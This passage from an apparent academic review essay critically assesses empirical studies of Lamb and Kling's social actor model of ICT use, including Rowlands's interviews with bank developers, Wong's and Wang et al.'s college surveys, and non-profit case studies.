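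By Rowlands's definition, a client has power over developers if they behave differently than they would have without the client. The interviews are quite good evidence of such power, since developers described writing documents and accepting schedules that they would not have chosen. However, the evidence comes only from the developers, who felt constrained. A client might have described sign-off as the only way to stop a failing project before it used up the whole budget.

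### Why Rowlands did not call it a test

Rowlands expected the model to be fairly easy to apply but found that it was not. Lamb and Kling gave few instructions for recognizing the four dimensions in an interview, and he acknowledged that he could have interpreted the behaviors in several ways.

He also wrote that his study was not a test of the model, and was surprised when reviewers at leading journals praised it as one. He returned to the literature on interpretive research, which confirmed his opinion. He argued that because he had used the model to interpret the transcripts, they could not serve as independent evidence for it. He claimed only that the model was plausible, since it had given him meaningful codes and a fresh view of how developers work.

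This argument goes too far in one respect. If an interview can't count against a theory that guided how it was read, then interviews can't test any social theory, even a simple one. But the claim that biotech companies search more when they file their own drug applications could easily be false, and a few well-chosen interviews might show that.

The better reason for caution is that the coding could not have shown the model to be wrong. Rowlands chose the match for each behavior after reading the transcripts, and with 30 interviews and sixteen broadly worded behaviors, he was almost certain to find one. A test would need a prediction made in advance. For example, if sign-off controls developers because funding depends on it, they should follow the method more closely on projects that need a client's money than on those the IT department funds, even when their opinion of the method is the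 same. A second researcher could also code the interviews without seeing Rowlands's matches, to see how often the two agreed.

In later work, Rowlands and Karlheinz Kautz found that the social actor model helped them identify where the clients' power came from but did not explain how the clients kept it. They added Scott's three pillars to show how rules and norms in the method passed that power on. They were still puzzled by how little the developers resisted, so they added a third theory, Cynthia Hardy's account of unobtrusive power.

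Hardy's theory distinguishes four kinds of power. People can control resources, such as the money for the next stage of a project, control who takes part in a decision, or influence what others regard as normal, so that a conflict never begins. The fourth kind belongs to the system as a whole rather than to any person. On this account, developers may comply with sign-off because they see it as simply how the bank does things.

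This explanation is reasonable but difficult to check, because there would also be no conflict if people agreed. Some developers did find sign-off helpful, since it gave them permission to start the next stage. Others were well aware of the clients' control and complained about it to Rowlands, which is hard to reconcile with the description of developers as oblivious to covert power. They may have kept quiet at work because they had little to gain from arguing with the people who paid for their projects. If so, the clients' visible control over money would explain their silence without Hardy's theory.

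Rowlands and Kautz continued to work on the subject for another decade, publishing *Power relations inscribed in the enactment of systems development methods* in the *Information Systems Journal* in 2021.

### A survey that favored the individual

IpKin Anthony Wong tried to test the model statistically in his 2007 dissertation at the University of Hawaii, where Lamb had been on the faculty, though she was not on his committee. He used a large survey of specialists on Japan in North America, with information on the organizations where they worked. He turned the model's four dimensions into variables and related them to eight types of ICT use. According to the dissertation's abstract, the results supported the model, but individual characteristics mattered more than the structure of the organization.

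Lamb and Kling criticized research for concentrating on the individual, but their model includes individuals. A survey can therefore support it in the weak sense of showing that variables from its dimensions are related to use. That doesn't establish whether relationships and institutions matter more than individual differences, and on that question Wong's result went against the emphasis of the California study.

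In a later paper, Wang, Fong, Wu and Wong (2016) analyzed answers, apparently from the same survey, from 564 specialists at 161 public colleges in the United States and Canada. The specialists' average age was 52, and about 87% were academic faculty. The researchers grouped 37 measures of ICT use into seven types, such as communication, word processing and information portals, and estimated how each type was related to the college's size, funding, resources and competitive culture.

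Four properties and seven types of use gave 28 relationships to estimate. Twelve were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The largest positive relationship was between a college's resources and the use of information portals. When resources were one standard deviation higher, portal use was 0.28 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. Larger colleges and more competitive ones also had somewhat higher levels of several types of use.

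Academics at better-funded colleges used ICTs less, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The coefficient for information portals was −0.51. Wang and colleagues suggested that rich colleges provide what people need directly, while people at poorer colleges have to find it online. Another possibility is that the effects of funding and resources are hard to separate. If the two usually go together, the survey includes few colleges that are high on one and low on the other. For a college one standard deviation above average on both, predicted portal use would be 0.23 standard deviations below average (0.28 − 0.51).

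The results are probably also less statistically significant than reported. There were about 3.5 respondents per college, and the researchers assigned each college's size and funding to all its respondents, then analyzed the 564 people individually. Professors at the same college share the same budget, so their responses are not independent evidence about its effect.

### What the comparison leaves out

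Together, the personal variables and the institutional ones, which described the colleges, explained between 14% and 33% of the variation in the seven types of use. Wang and colleagues reported that the personal variables explained more of it than the institutional ones, but did not publish the figures for this comparison. If that was true for every type, the institutional variables added less than 7 percentage points for communication and less than 17 for word processing.

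But the interpretation of the survey depends on which variables were counted as personal. Respondents gave their profession and academic rank as well as their age and gender. Rank is a position in an institution, and Lamb and Kling would presumably say that a professor and a doctoral candidate use technology differently because they have different duties and answer to different people. If rank was counted as personal, part of what was attributed to individuals is evidence for the social actor model.

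The institutional side left out most of what Lamb had found important in California. It covered a college's size, funding, resources and culture, but did not cover who asked a professor for information, who received it or which outside organization required it. Two colleagues in the same department would get the same scores on all four measures, even if only one of them reported to an outside funder every quarter.

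Wang and colleagues offered a narrower interpretation, that personal differences show more among academics because they have a lot of freedom in how they work. This seems right, and it suggests that how much personal differences matter depends on the job. The bank's developers, for example, had little freedom to skip sign-off, even if they disliked paperwork.

Two other dissertations on the University of Hawaii list also give weight to people's own judgments, though neither tested the social actor model. In a 2003 study, Sonja Wiley-Patton, whose committee included Lamb, surveyed pediatricians using an extended version of the technology acceptance model. Perceived usefulness strongly predicted whether they intended to use Internet-based health applications, while ease of use made no significant difference. Tsui-Chuan Lin studied four Taiwanese television stations that had adopted digital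 news systems early, and found that individual and organizational factors influenced the decision more than the wider environment did. However, the stations were all in the same national industry, which limits how much the environment could have explained.

*Problematic Assimilation of ICTs in Radiology Practices*, a case study that starts from the model, challenges the idea that adopting a technology is an individual choice. It also points out that people who adopt a system may not go on to use it successfully. Pereira and Cullen's (2009) conference paper, *Exploring ICT Use in Voluntary Sector Organizations*, used the model to propose a framework for such organizations. De Silva Senapathy (2016), from the same university, also started from the model in *Exploring the use of ICTs in non-profit sector organisations*, which examined four New Zealand organizations that support older people,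 including a hospice.

The information that clients needed and funders demanded shaped how the four non-profits used their systems. Staff often worked away from the office, records had gaps, and the client databases were limited, so the figures on services did not show how much good the organizations were doing. A questionnaire for individual staff could have shown that they disliked the database, but probably not that it recorded the wrong things for funders. De Silva Senapathy also found that some employees informally provided technical support to others, so a person's skill with a system may depend on nearby colleagues.

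These studies did not measure individual differences in a way that allowed comparison, and the survey did not measure relationships in detail. Each method is better at finding the kind of influence its researchers were looking for. Researchers could compare the two influences by following academics who change jobs. If the academics' use of technology soon resembled that of their new colleagues, the institution would seem to matter most. If they kept their old habits, the individual would seem to matter most. This comparison would still need some care, because people choose where to move.

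Researchers have also questioned the division into four dimensions. Wong (2009), in *Use of Ict in Organizations*, a book based on his research, suggested that three would be enough. The abstract of De Silva Senapathy's thesis lists technology in place of interactions, although the chapters on the four organizations keep Lamb and Kling's original headings. Three dimensions may well describe survey results more simply if answers on two of the four rise and fall together, but that would not make those two the same. Large colleges may tend to have many outside partners, for example, but a researcher would still want to know whether a professor searched because of the college's size or because of a particular partner.

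### Whether to replace the word "user"

Rowlands thought that even the word "use" was misleading, because it suggests an objective tool that is separate from its setting. He preferred "enactment", which covers how people fit a technology to a particular project within the limits of their organization. "Enactment" better describes what the bank's developers did when they skipped steps of the method. But it is harder to measure than use, which researchers can track by counting, for example, a librarian's database searches. It is not clear what they would count as an enactment, or how they would tell whether enactment had increased over time.

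Others kept the word "user" and looked more closely at whom it covers. Ferneley and Light studied how relationships between groups of users changed as technology spread through the workplace, and introduced the category of bystander. Lamb and Kling leave bystanders out by defining a social actor as someone who uses ICTs. The physicians in the biotech librarian's profiles, for example, may never use the database, but they have a large stake in what the librarian finds. The identities dimension covers them mainly as subjects of the librarian's work.

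The 2023 article *Reconceptualizing users* keeps the word "user" but argues that its meaning has shifted. People now use digital technologies for personal as well as professional purposes, and they can also be partners of a system or be used by it. Someone who reviews a restaurant online, for instance, uses the website and also supplies the content that attracts other visitors.

The article is relevant to Lamb and Kling's proposal mainly because it raises the question of where the proposal applies. Their social actor belongs to an organization and acts on its behalf, so the concept does not obviously apply to a person choosing a restaurant for dinner. One could extend it to families and groups of friends, who also have expectations and make demands. But friends' expectations are much harder to document than the requirements of regulators, clients and partners, which a researcher can look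 up or ask about and which gave the model much of its explanatory value in California.

The idea that systems use people departs less from the model. The IT director in Lamb and Poster's study wanted to build profiles from employees' Web logs, so employees would have supplied the system with information simply by doing their jobs.

The term "social actor" can also be too general. De Silva Senapathy identified five main roles in the non-profits, arranged in three tiers, and linked each to particular ways of handling information. Calling everyone in a hospice a social actor emphasizes that they work with and for other people, but a designer also needs to know who records a visit and who reports it to the funder.
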